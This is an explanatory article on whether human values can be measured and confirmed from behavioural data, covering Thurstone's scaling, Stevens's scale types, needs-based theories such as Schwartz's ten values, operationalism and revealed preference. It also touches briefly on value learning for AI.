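# Can human values be measured and confirmed from behavioural data?

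## What it means to measure a value and to confirm a claim about it

Measuring human values means trying to find out by observation, and if possible in numbers, what people treat as worth pursuing or protecting. Psychologists have tried to do this since at least the 1920s. Philosophers, economists and management scientists had joined them by the 1950s, and engineers now rely on some version of it when they train machines on records of human choices. Researchers use behavioural data, which are records of what people do (their choices, purchases, clicks and use of time), and self-reports, which are answers to questionnaires. They disagree about how much either can establish, partly because they disagree about what "value", "measure" and "confirm" mean.

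Suppose a nurse keeps volunteering for night shifts. At least four explanations fit the hospital's two years of rotas. The nurse may value money, since nights pay more. The nurse may like quiet work, or may feel a duty to patients whom few colleagues want to look after at night. Or the nurse may prefer day shifts but wrongly believe that none are free.

A value is something a person treats as worth pursuing or protecting across many situations, and uses to judge particular options. If duty is one of the nurse's values, it should also affect what the nurse does outside work. A preference is narrower than a value, since it is a person's ranking of one option above another on a particular occasion, such as this Tuesday's night shift over Wednesday's day shift. Logicians build the theory of preference from two comparisons, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives as "better" and "equal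 in value to". People with quite different values can have the same preference, and a nurse with steady values may change preferences when the pay changes.

A need is a condition whose lack harms a person whether or not they want it. The nurse needs sleep, however strong their sense of duty. A belief is about how things are and, unlike a value, can be plainly false. A nurse who misunderstands the rota may keep choosing nights while valuing evenings at home above everything the hospital offers. The nurse may also choose nights out of habit, having started for a reason that no longer applies and ticked the same box every month since.

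Neither everyday nor scholarly usage keeps these things separate. In the opening part of Williams and Albert's *Values*, the sociologist Robin Williams noted that the word can cover likes, duties, desires, wants, needs and much else. He excluded only reflexes, such as an eyeblink or a knee jerk, because they express no value. According to *Values as Motives*, scholars still have no agreed theory of the concept, although a dozen fields rely on it.

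The factual question of what the nurse values differs from the normative question of what is worth valuing, and whether answering the first ever settles the second is a separate argument. *The Measurement of Value* (1954), by the American psychologist Louis Thurstone, describes an experiment that keeps the two questions apart. Thurstone gave high-school students pairs of offences and asked which of each pair was more serious, once just before they saw a film about the life of a gambler, once a few days after, and once about six months later. After the film they rated gambling a much more serious offence than before. This finding describes the students' judgements and leaves open how serious gambling really is. Thurstone wanted to leave that open because he thought social scientists earned their low prestige by mixing their own judgements into what they described.

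### Three kinds of scale

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to report on whether anyone could measure human sensation. Its 19 members were still divided when they reported in 1940. One of them held that a law relating the strength of a sensation to the strength of its stimulus was meaningless until somebody could say what it meant to add sensations together. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, proposed resolving the dispute by defining measurement as the assignment of numerals to things according to rules. He then asked which rules were used, because the rules determine which comparisons between the numbers are meaningful.

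On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers has meaning. The Mohs scale, for example, grades minerals from 1 for the softest to 10 for the hardest, but any other increasing series of numbers would record the same order. A mineral at 8 is harder than one at 4, but not necessarily twice as hard, and the step from 8 to 9 need not equal the step from 9 to 10.

An interval scale also allows differences to be compared. A rise from 10 to 30 degrees Celsius is twice the rise from 10 to 20, and this is still true in Fahrenheit, where the rises are 36 and 18 degrees. The ratio of two temperatures, however, depends on where the scale puts its zero, which is a convention. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out, an object at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 30. In Fahrenheit, the same two objects are at 140 and 86 degrees.

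A ratio scale has a zero that means "none", so ratios stay the same when the unit changes. A twelve-hour shift is twice as long as a six-hour shift, whether we measure them in hours or minutes.

Claims about values, like claims about minerals and temperatures, require different scales. "The nurse values duty more than money" requires an ordinal scale. "Duty is further above money than money is above quiet" requires an interval scale. "The nurse values duty twice as much as money" requires a ratio scale, so there must be a definite sense in which a person could value a thing at zero. Questionnaires rarely support claims that strong. When people mark from 1 to 7 how strongly they agree with a statement, there is no obvious reason to think that conviction increases as much from 5 to 6 as from 6 to 7, yet a researcher who averages the answers treats the steps as equal. Stevens knew that psychologists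 did this constantly and saw no point in outlawing it, since it often led to fruitful results, but he warned that such averages are wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal.

Velleman and Wilkinson dispute the scheme in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*. They complain that people who use Stevens's labels to decide which statistics to run ignore objections as old as the labels and decades of progress in data analysis. Anyone who agrees with them still has to say what "twice as much" means for a given score before using the phrase.

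### Confirmation, latent variables and identifiability

An observation confirms a claim when it gives people more reason to believe the claim than they had before. How strongly it does so depends on how much more likely the observation is if the claim is true than if a rival claim is true. By this standard, the nurse's rotas confirm very little, because a long run of night shifts is about equally likely whether the nurse loves money, loves quiet, is dutiful or is misinformed.

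A change in the nurse's circumstances would help if the explanations imply different responses to it. If the hospital stops paying extra for nights, a nurse who volunteered for the money should stop, while one who likes the quiet, feels a duty or thinks the day rota is full should continue. If a manager then shows the nurse next month's rota with eleven day shifts empty, a nurse who volunteered because the day rota seemed full should stop too. Such tests confirm a claim only to a degree, since a nurse who keeps volunteering after both changes may feel a duty or may just like the quiet.

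Thurstone tested whether people's ratings of foods could predict their menu choices. Several hundred men used nine descriptive phrases to rate how much they liked or disliked each of forty foods, which took them under five minutes. They also ticked what they would be likely to choose from each of sixteen menus. From the ratings alone, Thurstone's group predicted what share of the men would pick each item, making 56 predictions in all. The largest error was between 3 and 4 per cent, except for the choice between roast beef and fried chicken, where it was 8. The predictions could have failed and mostly did not, which is real support for the scaling method. That support is limited because the men only ticked items on paper, so one set of self-reports predicted another, and because food preferences are quite different from values.

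Duty raises a further difficulty because no hospital can log it. A researcher can log only things that duty might influence, such as whether the nurse stays late, covers for sick colleagues, or agrees with certain statements about patients. Duty is then a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that the researcher infers from several observed indicators, on the assumption that it influences all of them. Thurstone had the core of this idea when he discussed a doctoral dissertation by the sociologist Samuel Stouffer, who compared what people said about Prohibition on an attitude scale with their drinking behaviour. The two agreed fairly well. Thurstone denied that this validated the scale, because a person's words and actions can be consistent with each other and still misrepresent what the person feels. He thought that friends would have to ask in private, when the person felt free to speak,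 to learn the real attitude. A private answer may be a better indicator, but inferring the attitude from it still requires an assumption about what makes people candid.

Identifiability means that unlimited data of a given kind would single out one answer. A lack of identifiability is different from a shortage of data, though the two are easy to confuse. If nothing about the nurse's pay, ward or information ever changes, ten more years of rotas will not narrow down the four explanations.

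The same problem arises in exact form in the study of gambling. Suppose a person is indifferent between $4 for certain and a ticket that pays $10 if some event occurs and nothing otherwise. In the standard theory, the worth of $4 to this person then equals the probability they give the event multiplied by the worth of $10. They may value money at face value and put the probability at 0.4, or they may value it at the square root of the amount, so that $4 is worth 2 and $10 about 3.16, and put the probability at 0.63. Both accounts fit the choice. Offering more tickets on the same event may not help, because both accounts will still fit if the person always trades a ticket for four-tenths of its prize. The psychologist Ward Edwards pressed this problem on economists in 1953. Moscati's *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s* (2016) explains that an experimenter who knows neither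 what money is worth to people nor what probabilities they believe in has two unknowns in one equation. In the nurse's case, the two unknowns are a taste for nights and a mistake about days.

### Attempts at a science of values

Thurstone published a method of paired comparisons for social values in 1927, and later recalled that colleagues shuddered at the title of another paper, "Attitudes Can Be Measured". The method starts from the fact that people are bad at saying how good something is and fairly good at saying which of two things is better. Show judges two specimens of handwriting many times and their verdicts will vary. Thurstone assumed that the impression each specimen makes varies around a mean in a bell curve. If specimens j and k have means S<sub>j</sub> and S<sub>k</sub> and spreads σ<sub>j</sub> and σ<sub>k</sub>, and the variations are independent, then

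proportion judging j better than k = Φ( (S<sub>j</sub> − S<sub>k</sub>) / √(σ<sub>j</sub>² + σ<sub>k</sub>²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. So the proportions, which anyone can count, yield the distances between the means, which nobody can see.

The model's chief merit is that data can contradict it. Suppose the spreads are equal and the denominator is the unit. If 84 per cent of verdicts favour A over B, A lies one unit above B; if 69 per cent favour B over C, B lies half a unit above C. A must then lie one and a half units above C, and about 93 per cent of verdicts should favour A over C. If only 75 per cent do, the distances do not add up and no single scale fits all three. In *The Measurement of Psychological Value* (1929), Thurstone would not call a numerical description measurement if it failed this additive test.

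A scale of this kind has an arbitrary zero and an arbitrary unit, so it is an interval scale. In the early 1950s Thurstone tried to find a zero that was not arbitrary. Several hundred people ranked possible birthday presents and also said whether they would rather have presents A and B together or C alone. If the worth of A and B together is the sum of their separate worths, only one position of the zero makes the sums correct. This assumption is strong, and Thurstone claimed it only for a few different objects.

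Nearly all of this rests on self-reports. Around 1930, Thurstone tried to chart one person's tastes for imaginary combinations of goods. In 1942 the economist Milton Friedman and the statistician Allen Wallis raised a lasting objection, that a proper experiment needs "actual reactions to actual stimuli". In 1953 John Goheen, who chaired Stanford's philosophy department, obtained money from the Ford Foundation and two military research offices for what became the Stanford Value Theory Project. The philosophers J. C. C. McKinsey, Patrick Suppes and Donald Davidson worked on it, and Suppes and Davidson later brought in the psychologist Sidney Siegel for an experiment with real money. *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value* (1955), by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, used value theory to state formal conditions that a choice must meet to count as rational. They were interested in the pattern of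 a person's choices, whatever the person wanted.

The philosopher C. West Churchman came to the subject through more practical work. Churchman spent the Second World War on quality control for small-arms ammunition, then helped to found operations research, the use of scientific methods to improve the decisions of organisations. *C. West Churchman*, a biography from INFORMS, the field's professional society, lists the measurement of human values among Churchman's main early concerns. This work included "An Approximate Measure of Value", written with Russell Ackoff in 1954. The University of California Academic Senate places *Prediction and Optimal Decision: Philosophical Issues of a Science of Values* (1961) first in a series of books in which Churchman connected science and planning with action and ethics. This programme went beyond measuring what a client wants. *Operational research and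 ethics* (Ormerod and Ulrich, 2013) credits Churchman with being the first in the United States to systematically question the values that operations researchers took for granted, and by 1968 Churchman was calling the improvement of systems "a problem of the ethics of whole systems". Churchman took up the factual and normative questions together, whereas Thurstone had worked to separate them.

The phrase "value science" is associated with the philosopher Robert S. Hartman, whose *The Structure of Value* appeared in 1967. Hartman began from the axiom that a thing is good to the extent that it fulfils its concept. A good chair has all the properties in the concept of a chair. If there are ten, each counts for a tenth, and a chair with eight scores eight-tenths. He distinguished three dimensions of value by the number of properties involved, which is finite for constructs of thought, countably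 infinite for things in the world and uncountably infinite for persons.

This is deduction from concepts, which is different from measuring values in behaviour. Applied to the nurse, Hartman's rule would grade how good a nurse this is, which is not the question here. No rota could count against the axiom, because the axiom makes no prediction about rotas. Pomeroy (2005) later tried to support the theory empirically by combining it with cognitive psychology and standard tests of validity. Any success would be due to the tests, which have to meet the same standards as Thurstone's.

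### Five positions and five questions

There are now roughly five views of how values can be measured. Some people hold that values rest on universal needs, so a researcher can state value postulates (general claims that people hold certain values) and draw testable predictions from them. Others define a value as whatever a stated choice procedure yields, so the procedure determines what the word means. A stricter group treats values as quantities, but assigns numbers to them only after a person's choices have passed tests of the axioms that the numbers presuppose. Many psychologists regard values as hidden traits, or latent variables, that are measured imperfectly through many indicators. And some philosophers and social scientists say that values are reasons, which an observer has to interpret by understanding, for example, what a nurse finds worthwhile about the night shift.

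They part on five questions:

- Are people's choices consistent enough to measure anything?
- Can a researcher measure the same values in everyone, across languages and cultures?
- Does behaviour single out one set of values, or do many sets always fit?
- What statistical result would confirm a claim that people hold a certain value?
- Should a measured value guide what a machine or an institution does?

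## Universal human needs as the basis of values

The first of the five positions is that everyone shares certain needs and that these needs shape what people care about. The nurse who keeps volunteering for night shifts, for example, needs sleep, food and safety, and so do the patients. If this position is right, a researcher can predict which values people hold and then check. The argument for it starts from harm.

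Needs depend on harm and not on what people want, so a diabetic who has never heard of insulin still needs it. Gough (2014), in *Climate Change and Sustainable Welfare*, uses this example to distinguish needs from preferences. The diabetic's need follows from how bodies work and what insulin does, whereas a nurse's preference for night shifts depends on the nurse's own attitudes.

Universal human needs are few and change slowly, because they follow from facts about the species. Humans are warm-blooded mammals with large brains, and their children depend on adults for many years. Everyone therefore needs food, warmth and close relationships. Gough expects future generations to have the same needs unless the human genome changes significantly.

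People rarely meet their needs alone, and to cooperate they have to talk about what they want. Schwartz (1994), in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, proposed that individuals and groups therefore turn the necessities of human life into values, which are conscious goals with names, such as security or obedience. If so, a researcher can state a value postulate for each need before collecting data, for example that people everywhere value safety.

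There are two ways to quantify such a postulate. One is to measure how far people's needs are satisfied. Doyal and Gough (1991), in *Physical Health and Autonomy*, suggest indicators that work across cultures and use the best level any country has reached as their standard. They used a lower standard for countries with fewer resources, and in the late 1980s they judged Costa Rica the best performer among middle-income countries and Sri Lanka the best among poor ones. The other way is to measure priority, or how important safety is to people when it competes with other goals. The two measures can diverge, since people who have always been safe may seldom think about safety.

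Starting from needs is attractive mainly because the list of values then does not come from the behaviour it has to explain. The psychologist Milton Rokeach compiled a well-known survey of 36 values from the literature, interviews in Michigan and words for personality traits. He hoped the list was comprehensive but said in 1973 that nobody could yet claim it was. A list compiled this way gives no reason to expect or rule out a 37th value. A list derived from needs does, and Schwartz accepted that his could fail the test. If his values are the basic ones, every culture should distinguish them, and if the list is complete, researchers should find no others in any culture.

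Needs also do not change when preferences do. Deprived people often lower their desires to match what they can get, so their choices may make them look content. But whether they are malnourished does not depend on what they have learned to expect.

### How the theories choose their needs

Abraham Maslow, whose theory is probably the most famous, looked for what drives people. His list runs from food, drink and sleep through safety, love and esteem to self-actualisation, the full use of one's abilities. He thought people generally turn to the later items once they have largely satisfied the earlier ones. If hungry and endangered people commonly put self-expression first, his ordering is wrong. Because every need on the list is already a motive, his theory hardly requires a separate step from needs to values, but it does depend on his being right about what people want.

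The philosopher Len Doyal and the social policy scholar Ian Gough rejected Maslow's theory because people can want what harms them and fail to want what they need. They ask instead what anyone must have to pursue any goal. A person has to form aims, hold beliefs about how to achieve them, and act. For this they need physical health and autonomy, which Doyal and Gough define as the ability to make informed choices about what to do and how to do it. Autonomy depends on mental health, understanding one's own culture, and having opportunities to take part in it. A monk and a stockbroker want different lives, but either would be badly off without health or autonomy.

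Evidence can also count for or against this theory. Cultures explain tuberculosis in different ways, but the disease disables people everywhere. Gough reports that severe depression likewise brings hopelessness, indecision and lack of energy in all cultures. Finding a society whose members carried on undisturbed by either illness would cast serious doubt on the theory. The needs it identifies are also hard to add up. More schooling does not help someone who is starving, so a single total for "need satisfaction" could hide a fatal shortage.

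Self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci, identifies needs by what happens to people without them. It lists three needs. Autonomy means regulating and endorsing one's own behaviour, whereas Doyal and Gough use the word for the ability to make informed choices. Competence means feeling able to get things done, and relatedness means feeling that one matters to others and that they care. A population whose members flourished in isolation from one another would refute the claim that relatedness is a universal need, and psychologists have looked for such exceptions in many countries.

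The Chilean economist Manfred Max-Neef listed nine needs: subsistence, protection, affection, understanding, participation, idleness, creation, identity and freedom. He held that these needs are the same in every culture and period, and that only their satisfiers, the things people use to meet them, change. For example, rice and bread both satisfy the need for food, and a tent and a flat both satisfy the need for shelter.

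The distinction between needs and satisfiers answers the complaint that talk of universal needs ignores culture, and Doyal and Gough adopted it. But it makes Max-Neef's list hard to refute. If people in some society seem to have no interest in participation, a defender can always say that they participate in a way the observer has missed. Doyal and Gough try to prevent this by looking for properties that satisfiers must have in every culture. Cuisines vary enormously, for example, but each must supply enough calories for the people who eat it. From such properties they derive eleven intermediate needs, including clean water and nutritious food, housing, education and security in childhood. They also expect diminishing returns, and a nutritionist can check whether there is a point beyond which more food brings no more health.

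### Schwartz's three requirements and ten values

The Israeli psychologist Shalom Schwartz has given the most detailed account of how values derive from needs. He starts from three requirements that every individual and society must cope with: the biological needs of individuals, the conditions for coordinated interaction, and the conditions for groups to function smoothly and survive. These requirements are broader than needs in the ordinary sense, since a group may require obedience that harms the member who obeys.

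Schwartz and Bilsky (1987), in *Toward A Universal Psychological Structure of Human Values*, derived eight types of value from universal human requirements and reported that 455 people in Israel and 331 in Germany distinguished between them as expected. By 1994, Schwartz's list had ten types.

| Value | Central goal | Requirements behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Individual, interaction |
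| Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | Individual, group |
| Benevolence | Welfare of people close to oneself | Individual, interaction, group |
| Conformity | Restraint of acts that upset others or break norms | Interaction, group |
| Tradition | Acceptance of cultural and religious customs | Group |
| Security | Safety and stability of self, relationships and society | Individual, interaction, group |
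| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Interaction, group |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Interaction, group |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Individual |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Individual |

Schwartz's derivations are short, informal arguments. He derives conformity from the need for people to restrain impulses that would hurt others, since otherwise interaction would not go smoothly and groups would not last. He derives self-direction from the individual's need for mastery together with the independence that interaction requires. He thinks universalism emerges only when people meet outsiders, see that their groups depend on each other, and notice that natural resources are scarce.

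The theory also covers how values conflict, since acting on one value affects others. Someone who pursues personal success will often have less time for people who need help, so achievement conflicts with benevolence. Someone who keeps to inherited customs will seldom seek novelty, so tradition conflicts with stimulation. Benevolence and conformity are compatible because both lead people to behave in ways that those close to them approve of. Schwartz arranged the values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. The table follows the order of the circle, so stimulation at the bottom is next to self-direction at the top. Tradition and conformity share one slice. Two broad oppositions summarise the circle: openness to change against conservation, and concern for others against self-enhancement.

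A researcher who knows which values correlate most and least with a behaviour can use the circle to predict the pattern of the other correlations. Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, gives the example of voting for a left-wing party. If such votes correlate most with universalism and least with security, the correlations should fall steadily from universalism to security along both sides of the circle, through benevolence, tradition and conformity on one side and through self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement and power on the other. Only 56 of the 40,320 possible orders of these eight values fit the prediction.

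That test is demanding, but less so than the figures suggest, because neighbouring values overlap in meaning. People who care about an exciting life will tend to care about a varied one largely because the two are similar. Finding the predicted order around the circle would support Schwartz's account of which values conflict, but it wouldn't show that the values come from universal needs. The same conflicts would arise if people had simply picked up all ten values from parents and teachers.

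### Security, from requirement to prediction

Security, for example, meets all three requirements. People need physical protection, they need to know what to expect from each other, and groups need some order. Schwartz combines these needs in one goal, the safety and stability of oneself, one's relationships and one's society.

People usually attach more importance to values they can easily act on and less to values that circumstances block. Those whose jobs give them freedom, for instance, come to care more about self-direction. The opposite holds for security and power, which matter more to people who have lived through economic hardship and social upheaval than to people in comfort and safety. Schwartz suggests that Maslow's distinction between deficit needs and growth needs can explain the difference, since a deficit need grows stronger when people cannot satisfy it.

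This is some of the best evidence that values are tied to needs, because the direction of the change depends on the kind of need. The evidence would be stronger if someone had predicted the reversal before seeing it. It also shows that we can't measure how much people value security by how secure they are, since less secure people tend to value it more.

Schwartz also predicts that older people should value security more, and gives three reasons for expecting this in Europe. Older Europeans grew up in poorer and more dangerous times, their strength and memory are declining, and they have families and positions to protect. Since all three reasons predict the same correlation between age and security, finding it cannot show which of them explain it. Following one generation over several decades would help. Their concern for security should stay roughly level as they age if only early hardship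 mattered, but rise if physical decline mattered.

A third prediction, that people who value security would see immigration as a threat, was only partly right. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) describes research led by Michele Vecchione in Italy, Spain and Germany that separated concern for one's own safety from concern for order in society. Concern for social order strongly predicted the belief that immigration has bad consequences, but concern for personal safety, which is closer to a biological need, did not. The single value "security" had combined the two. Schwartz and colleagues responded by dividing the ten values into 19, with personal and societal security as separate values.

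### The evolutionary version

Natural selection offers one explanation of why people would reliably come to want what they need. Ancestors who did not care about food, injury or the goodwill of their neighbours left fewer descendants than those who did. The philosopher Sharon Street treats it as a fact that Darwinian forces have deeply influenced what humans value. But selection favours reproduction, which is not the same as avoiding harm, so it can leave people with cravings that damage them.

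*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* (Dearnaley, 2025) applies the idea to value learning, the project of building machines that learn what people value and act on it. The best-known definition of what such machines should learn is Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Dearnaley finds this too loose and proposes defining human values as the preferences that nearly everyone shares because nearly everyone inherits the same behavioural adaptations. His examples include a sense of fairness, an aversion to incest, and a liking for flowers, parks and temperatures around 75°F.

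This definition yields only a partial ordering of options. It does not determine a single utility function, which assigns a number to every option so that preferred options get higher numbers. Almost everyone ranks human survival above extinction, but the shared adaptations do not settle many other comparisons, so a large number of utility functions would fit. The definition allows values to depend on circumstances. If people who grow up in dangerous times consistently give more weight to social cohesion, Dearnaley would count that tendency as a possible adaptation. He concedes that evolutionary hypotheses are easier to propose than to test.

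One commenter objected to Dearnaley that human values conflict constantly, both within and between people, and that some, such as ambition and the urge to dominate, would be dangerous in a machine. Dearnaley replied that his definition covers only what people share. The commenter answered that political questions tend to split people about evenly, so the shared part may be small where guidance is most needed. Dearnaley had also left open what to do if, say, 2 to 4 per cent of people carry different genes for these preferences.

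The same commenter argued that evolution favours loyalty to one's own tribe, and that concern for all humanity is a late and unusual development. Schwartz's condition on universalism suggests the same. Dearnaley agreed that evolution favoured tribal loyalty on the savannah, but said that in a world of eight billion people and nuclear-armed alliances it makes sense to treat the whole species as the tribe. That may be good advice, but it comes from thinking about consequences, not from the inherited preferences that were meant to define the target.

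Another commenter thought the proposal continued Yudkowsky's idea instead of replacing it, because evolved values would still have to be extrapolated to situations that no ancestor faced. Dearnaley largely agreed, and said that the word "alternative" in his subtitle was an oversimplification. He regards reflecting on one's values, and changing them when they do harm, as itself an evolved human trait.

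A more basic disagreement is over how much evolution specifies our values. A contributor to the discussion *Could you clarify what you mean by values not being "hack after evolutionary hack"?* sees values more as products of learning from simple signals, and rejects the view that genes determine much of value formation in a complicated way. In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala likewise identifies values with the brain's representations of how rewarding it expects things to be. If either is right, shared biology will produce shared values only to the extent that people also share experiences. Most people do share many, including a helpless infancy and dependence on others, so the postulates might still hold, but supporting them would require studying upbringing as well as ancestry.

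### Needs without values, and values without needs

A hunger striker needs food and refuses it. Doyal and Gough can accept this because they never claimed that people want what they need. Gough quotes the development scholar Des Gasper's remark that theories like theirs "lack a behavioural motor behind them". But if needs don't drive behaviour, the striker's need for food doesn't show what the striker values, and a theory of need on its own supplies no value postulates.

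Someone who wants to keep the postulates has to reply that hunger strikers do value food but rank a cause above it. A hunger strike puts pressure on a government only because everybody involved regards starving as a grave sacrifice. This reply is convincing for strikers but less so for people whose illness has taken away all interest in eating. For those cases, the defender has to fall back on the claim that most people in every society value food and safety. That claim can allow for exceptions, provided that someone specifies beforehand how many would refute it.

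Needs may also show up as limits on what a society can teach. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, Schwartz (2023) draws on work with Anat Bardi to argue that parents and teachers everywhere have to put up with some emphasis on pleasure and excitement, even when it disrupts social life. A society that had raised its members to give pleasure no weight would be evidence against this claim.

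Needs correspond only loosely to values. Schwartz says that security is a value but thirst is not, and his ten values include neither sleep nor food. Inferring a need from a value is also unreliable. Schwartz (2022) notes that achievement may serve to control anxiety and may also affirm a person's sense of competence, so we could not tell from the nurse's ambition which of these lay behind it.

Some values may not come from any universal need. Schwartz considered an eleventh type, spirituality, for goals such as inner harmony and meaning in life. He doubted that it followed from his three requirements and concluded that people might not recognise it in every culture. A less strict theorist could easily have derived it from group survival, since a shared faith plausibly helps a group to survive. Requirements this broad risk admitting almost any value, because almost anything people care about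 helps some group in some way.

Schwartz invited researchers in 18 countries to add values they thought his survey had missed. The additions correlated as expected with the existing ten values and no new basic value appeared, which reduces the worry a little. But the researchers had first assigned each addition to the existing value it seemed to express, so this was a better test of whether the additions fitted the ten values than of whether any value lay outside them.

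### Rival lists and broad needs

People who reason carefully from needs arrive at different lists, although they should arrive at the same one if needs determined values. Lijadi (2019), in *What are universally accepted human values that define 'a good life'?*, reviews 14 theories with different lists, and Gough cites a survey by Sabina Alkire that found 39 lists of dimensions of human development.

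The most awkward rival theory starts from similar premises. Gouveia, Milfont and colleagues (2015), in *Guiding Actions and Expressing Needs*, divide needs into survival and thriving, and goals into personal, social and central, where central goals are compatible with both of the others. Combining each type of need with each type of goal gives six basic values. For instance, survival needs and central goals give "existence", which covers health, stability and survival. Data from 5,176 Brazilian university students supported the scheme. Two different derivations of values from needs have therefore each passed tests by their own authors, and Gouveia and colleagues say that needs and values do not correspond perfectly.

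Defenders point to how much the lists share. Gough finds his own basic needs in Martha Nussbaum's list of human capabilities and in self-determination theory, and says that he and Doyal reached their conclusion independently of the psychologists. Schwartz, by contrast, wrote in 1992 that his values form a continuum and that his way of dividing it was arbitrary. He and his colleagues have since compared it to the colour spectrum. Languages can divide the same spectrum into six colours or eleven, and researchers can likewise divide the continuum into ten values or 19, as suits their purpose.

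If this is right, the disagreement over lists is much less damaging, but the postulates have to be weakened. Studies could then show that some ways of dividing values predict better than others, as the split in security did, but not that there are exactly ten values.

A harder problem is how general a theory of needs should be. The philosopher Kate Soper argues in *A Theory of Human Need*, her review of Doyal and Gough's book, that the more a theory keeps to basic goals, the less it will offend relativists and the less it can help policymakers. Hardly anyone denies that people need to avoid serious harm, but people disagree about what that requires. The same trade-off affects prediction. The claim that people value food is unlikely to be wrong because it is too general to predict what anyone will eat.

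Doyal and Gough reply with their intermediate needs, which are specific enough to check and general enough to hold everywhere. They add that experts cannot settle the details without the practical knowledge of the people concerned. Schwartz's work suggests a different reply, which is to predict changes and comparisons rather than particular acts. For example, the claim that concern for security rises after an economic collapse is specific enough to test, even though it does not predict what any one person will do.

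Behavioural data record particular acts, however, and people can act differently on the same value. The psychologist Greg Maio, in The Psychologist, gives the example of family security, which people value everywhere but which leads to different behaviour in Brazil and in the United Kingdom. Even within one hospital, a nurse who values security might take night shifts for the extra pay or refuse them to avoid walking home in the dark. A researcher cannot use the rota as evidence for or against the postulate of universal needs without first finding out whether security means income or physical safety to this nurse, which a list of those needs does not show.

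## Values defined by the procedure that measures them

A researcher who cannot tell what "security" means to the nurse can instead define it by a measurement procedure. Suppose the hospital offers a taxi home after night shifts and deducts the fare from the nurse's pay. The researcher could define the nurse's concern for personal safety as the highest fare at which the nurse still takes the taxi, and the nurse's concern for income by how small a bonus will bring them in on a day off. These are operational definitions, since each defines a quantity by the procedure used to measure it. Operationalists think that all value terms should be defined this way, and that once they are, it makes no sense to ask whether the fare "really" measures concern for safety.

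Operationalists argue from disputes that no observation could settle. Suppose two researchers agree about everything a nurse would do or say in any situation, including what the nurse would admit to a friend in private. One still holds that the nurse values duty, and the other that the nurse only seems to. An operationalist concludes that there is nothing to decide between them. On this view, a claim about a value has content only to the extent that some procedure would show it true or false. "Nurses value duty" is compatible with almost any rota, whereas "half the nurses on this ward will cover for a sick colleague at ordinary pay" could turn out wrong next week. This requirement also rules out the kind of excuse that made Max-Neef's list of needs so hard to refute.

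### From Bridgman's physics to Stevens's psychology

Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist, reached this view partly through laboratory work. The philosopher Hasok Chang explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) that Bridgman created pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had before. Every known gauge broke down, so he had to devise new ways to measure pressure. Einstein's work on simultaneity also impressed him. Physicists had used the word "simultaneous" both for events in one place and for events far apart, but judging the distant case takes a different procedure, which they had not specified.

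In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), Bridgman drew the general lesson that "the concept is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". His main example was length. We measure a football pitch with a tape, the distance to the moon by timing light there and back, and the distance to a remote star by a long chain of inference. Bridgman held that, strictly speaking, these procedures define different concepts, which ought to have different names. He let physicists keep a single name if the procedures agreed wherever more than one could be used, but only as a practical convenience.

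Stevens, who set out his types of scale a decade later, brought the idea into psychology in two 1935 papers. His teacher Edwin Boring had already taken a similar view in 1923, arguing that intelligence, as something measurable, is at first just "what the tests test". In *Psychological operationisms at Harvard*, Verhaegh found from Boring's comments on the drafts that Boring wrote some of the most sweeping sentences in Stevens's 1935 work. Stevens added that every operation comes down to a discrimination, such as an observer telling whether a pointer has reached a mark. On this view, measuring what a nurse values would mean recording which situations the nurse responds to differently.

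Bridgman and Stevens disagreed about whether an operation could be private. Stevens wanted operations to be public and repeatable, so that psychology could do without private experience. Bridgman thought he could only check and understand a result for himself, and called these acts "as private as my toothache". A nurse who silently asks why they keep volunteering is performing an operation in Bridgman's sense, but Stevens could use only the answer the nurse gives aloud.

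Bridgman recommended the idea as an attitude, and warned that concepts were too hazy for a clean logical analysis. Stevens offered it as a definite procedure for defining and validating concepts, meant to end the need for revolutions in psychology. Bridgman complained to a colleague that Stevens's version was "just plain twisted".

Most psychology students now learn a version looser than either. *Of Immortal Mythological Beasts* (Green, 1992) gives the usual classroom example, in which a researcher who cannot measure anger directly measures loudness of voice or blood pressure and calls that the operational definition. But a symptom of anger is different from anger itself, so a researcher who calls these measures symptoms is no longer defining anger by the procedure that measures it.

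### Revealed preference

Economists took the idea furthest. Beck (2024) writes in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* that most economists of the 1930s thought utility could not be measured, and that in 1938 Paul Samuelson set out to remove it from the theory of demand by working from choices alone. If a shopper buys one bundle of goods when another was affordable, the shopper has revealed a preference for the first. An economist needs only the prices and quantities, both of which can be observed. In *Preferences and Positivist Methodology in Economics*, Clarke sees a clear echo of Bridgman in Samuelson's later claim that this approach gave the theory "operationally meaningful foundations".

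Suppose a shopper buys only bread and milk. In the first week a loaf costs $1 and a litre of milk $2, written as (1, 2). In the second week the prices are (2, 1). The table gives the cost of four bundles, each written with loaves first and litres second.

| Bundle | Cost at prices (1, 2) | Cost at prices (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 4) | $10 | $8 |
| (4, 2) | $8 | $10 |
| (8, 1) | $10 | $17 |
| (1, 8) | $17 | $10 |

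Say the shopper buys (2, 4) in the first week and (4, 2) in the second. Each purchase costs $10, and the other bundle would have cost $8 that week. So the shopper has revealed a preference for each bundle over the other.

No utility function fits both purchases if the shopper always prefers more of both goods. In the first week, the shopper could have spent the full $10 on (5, 2.5), which has more of both goods than (4, 2). The shopper chose (2, 4) instead, so (2, 4) must have at least as much utility as (5, 2.5), and therefore more than (4, 2). The same reasoning about the second week gives (4, 2) more utility than (2, 4). The assumption about preferring more is needed because someone who didn't care what they ate could buy anything without contradiction.

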